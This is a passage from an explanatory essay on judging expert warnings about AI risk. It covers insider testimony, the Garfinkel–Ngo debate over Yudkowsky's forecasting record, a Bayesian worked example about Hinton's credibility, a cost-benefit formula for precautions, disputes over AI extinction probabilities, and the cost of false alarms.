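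If the warnings were advertising, we would expect executives to sound more alarmed in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned in September 2026, reported the opposite. According to International Business Times, he wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear privately, and that their belief in the danger "is not a marketing stunt". He also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff hold this belief and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to say to promote itself.

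This is fairly good evidence that many of the people who build AI mean what they say. But outsiders can't check Coxon's account of private conversations, and employees who aren't worried seldom resign with a public statement. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Senior staff may know more, but they have also spent longer among colleagues who share the belief. Sincere people can still be wrong, as Wiener was when he gave up paid work because of his fears about automatic factories and the mass unemployment he forecast didn't happen.

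A company's admissions that a safeguard failed, or that it has no plan, deserve more trust than its boasts about what its next model will do, because the boasts serve its interests. People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang, who called Hinton's 10% unscientific, runs the company that sells most of the chips. Motives are weak evidence of who is right when both sides stand to gain.

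### Yudkowsky's past errors

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see. Somebody who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. There may never be a day when people can check a structural argument that has no date, so a warner's record of forecasts is less help in judging it.

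Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, applied this kind of evidence to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel gave several examples of earlier overconfidence:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to human extinction by default.
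- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers with little computing power building an AI that would rewrite its own code and quickly transform the world. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data.

Garfinkel concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more than to those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He did not claim that the danger was small, and he thought Yudkowsky's arguments were well worth reading.

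The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a mixed record comes with doing original work. He argued that most people without embarrassing predictions have never made a big claim. In his view, deferring to someone is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and Yudkowsky has done better on that measure than almost anyone. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would still give his outlook a lot of weight after correcting for that.

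Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker does not necessarily assign unusually reliable probabilities. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, explained why the probabilities matter to funders. Preventing a pandemic that could cause extinction matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, but in more than half of futures if that chance is below 50%.

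Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's errors against his long experience and early insights, and that he had used the examples that first came to mind. Examples chosen this way, like the famous dismissals of atomic energy and flight, cannot show how often a forecaster is wrong. But Garfinkel still thought they showed that Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that being first is not always a good sign, since one way to be early is to be more confident than the evidence allows.

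Ngo and Garfinkel are partly answering different questions. Ngo's defence holds for structural arguments, because the person who first describes a mechanism deserves credit if others later observe it. Garfinkel's criticism is sound when applied to forecasts and probabilities. A reader can therefore take Yudkowsky's mechanism seriously while giving little weight to his near-certainty.

### How much should Hinton's error about radiologists count?

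Hinton was badly wrong about radiologists and now warns that people may lose control of AI. How much his error should count against this warning depends on how far the two judgements rest on the same knowledge.

A reader initially gives a 20% chance to the claim that advanced AI systems will tend to escape human control, and is 70% sure that Hinton is a good judge of such things. A good judge would issue the warning 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A poor judge would issue it half the time either way, so a poor judge's warning is no evidence.

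Before the reader learns about the radiologists, the probability that Hinton issues the warning is

- 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 if the claim is true
- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29 if it is false.

His warning therefore multiplies the odds by 0.71 ÷ 0.29 = 2.45, from 1:4 to about 0.61:1. The reader's credence in the claim rises from 20% to 38%.

Now the reader learns about the failed forecast. Suppose that a good judge would make such an error 30% of the time and a poor judge 80% of the time. If the same skill lies behind both judgements, the probability that Hinton is a good judge falls to

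(0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.47.

If the same skill lies behind both judgements, the probability that Hinton is a good judge of the control question falls from 0.7 to 0.47, and the credence in the control claim falls from 38% to 31%. If the two judgements have nothing in common, the error changes neither number. If there is a one in four chance that the same skill lies behind both, the probability that he is a good judge is 0.25 × 0.47 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.64, and the credence in the claim is 36%.

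Even if the reader stopped trusting Hinton altogether, their credence would only return to its original 20%, because discrediting an expert's testimony doesn't show that the opposite is true.

It is hard to decide how much the two judgements share. Gans observes that scientists often extend what they know into calls for action that they don't fully understand. Hinton's forecast about radiologists required knowledge of hospitals, insurance and patients' demand for scans. The claim that training can give a network unintended goals draws on his own field, so that part of his warning seems to share little with the radiology forecast. His forecast of an AI "Chernobyl" is much more like the radiology forecast, so the old error should count against it almost in full. A fair record would also include his successes, such as being right about neural networks, which he worked on for decades while most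 of his field doubted them.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A reader who has weighed the evidence still has to decide whether to support a precaution. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

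Suppose the virologist's epidemic has a 2% chance of happening and would do $10 trillion of damage, and a screening law would remove 30% of the risk and cost $2 billion. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.3 × $10 trillion = $60 billion, thirty times the cost.

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the smallest probability that justifies the precaution, *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*). For the screening law, this threshold is about one in 1,500, so the law is justified whether the true chance is 1% or 5%. A complete ban on selling DNA by post that removed 90% of the risk but cost $500 billion would have a threshold of 5.6%. A reader who accepts the 2% figure should therefore support the law and reject the ban.

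The five parts of a warning affect different terms in this calculation. The capability, mechanism and consequence all affect *p*, and the remedy determines *r*. If the warner has the mechanism wrong, *r* may be close to zero even though the harm is real, because the precaution addresses the wrong cause. The calculation also has to count any damage the precaution does, such as the nerve disease that followed the swine flu vaccine of 1976 or the shortage of doctors that Hinton's advice would have caused. The date matters for whether to wait. Waiting does little damage if better evidence will arrive before the harm, but it does a lot with long-lived gases such as CFCs.

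### Are the probabilities too unreliable?

For AI, some critics reject the first number in the formula. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability and that none of them works for human extinction:

- They can count similar past events, as car insurers do. But no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI.
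- They can calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers do this for large asteroids by extending the pattern of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- They can rely on judgement. In the tournament of 2022, a fairly worried AI expert (at the 75th percentile) gave a 12% chance of extinction by 2100, at least 100 times the figure that a fairly unworried superforecaster (at the 25th percentile) gave.

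A good track record doesn't solve this problem, they say, because the usual scores barely penalize a forecaster for overestimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better. They also think estimates of AI risk are probably too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

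The figure of a hundred million comes from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million, the forecaster's own figures would imply only a 5% chance that none of them would happen, so the exaggeration would soon show. This test is little help with extinction because nobody can assemble 300 comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's main point therefore stands. They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, rather than a guess.

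Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently. Numbers also show how opinion changes. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion, while newspapers were publishing confident and contradictory articles. That is a single success, though, and wars are much more common than extinction.

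Putting a number on a risk also lets readers spot contradictions that they couldn't see if the risk were only called "tiny". One of Hickman's examples shows this, apparently by accident. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which this person thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000.

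A government that refuses to give a probability still has to decide. If it rejects the screening law in the example, it is acting as if the chance of an epidemic were below one in 1,500. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an unsupported number should carry little weight, especially when the possible loss is the whole human race. With a loss that large, even an invented one-in-a-billion risk could seem to justify almost any precaution. A reader should first ask for some evidence that the mechanism is at work.

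The tournament's median estimates of the risk of extinction by AI were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Both groups should support a precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, and both should reject one that is worthwhile only above 10%. They need to settle their disagreement only for precautions with thresholds between their two estimates. Hickman quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as favouring policies compatible with a range of estimates, so on this point the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

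### The cost of repeated false alarms

If a government acts on every 2% risk, on average only one in fifty of those dangers would have become real without the precautions. Most people would see the other 49 as false alarms, even if the policy was excellent. If each danger was like the virologist's, for example, fifty screening laws would cost $100 billion and save about $3 trillion.

Those alarms do further harm if people stop listening. Suppose that 80% of people follow the first warning and that each false alarm reduces this share by a tenth. After five false alarms 47% still follow, and after 49 fewer than 1% do, even though the fiftieth warning might be real. The *C* in the formula should therefore include this loss of trust, which can rule out a precaution that would otherwise be only just worthwhile. Garfinkel points out that exaggerated warnings can also draw money away from other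 dangers, make people anxious, and lead outsiders to dismiss the whole concern.

How quickly false alarms erode trust depends partly on how the warner states the risk. Someone who says that an epidemic is coming loses credibility when it doesn't come, but someone who gives it a 2% chance has already said that it probably won't. The choice of precaution also matters. A screening law requires little of the public, whereas in the swine flu campaign the government asked everyone to have an injection. If President Ford had stored the vaccine instead, the government would still have spent some money on a false alarm, but it would have lost very little trust.
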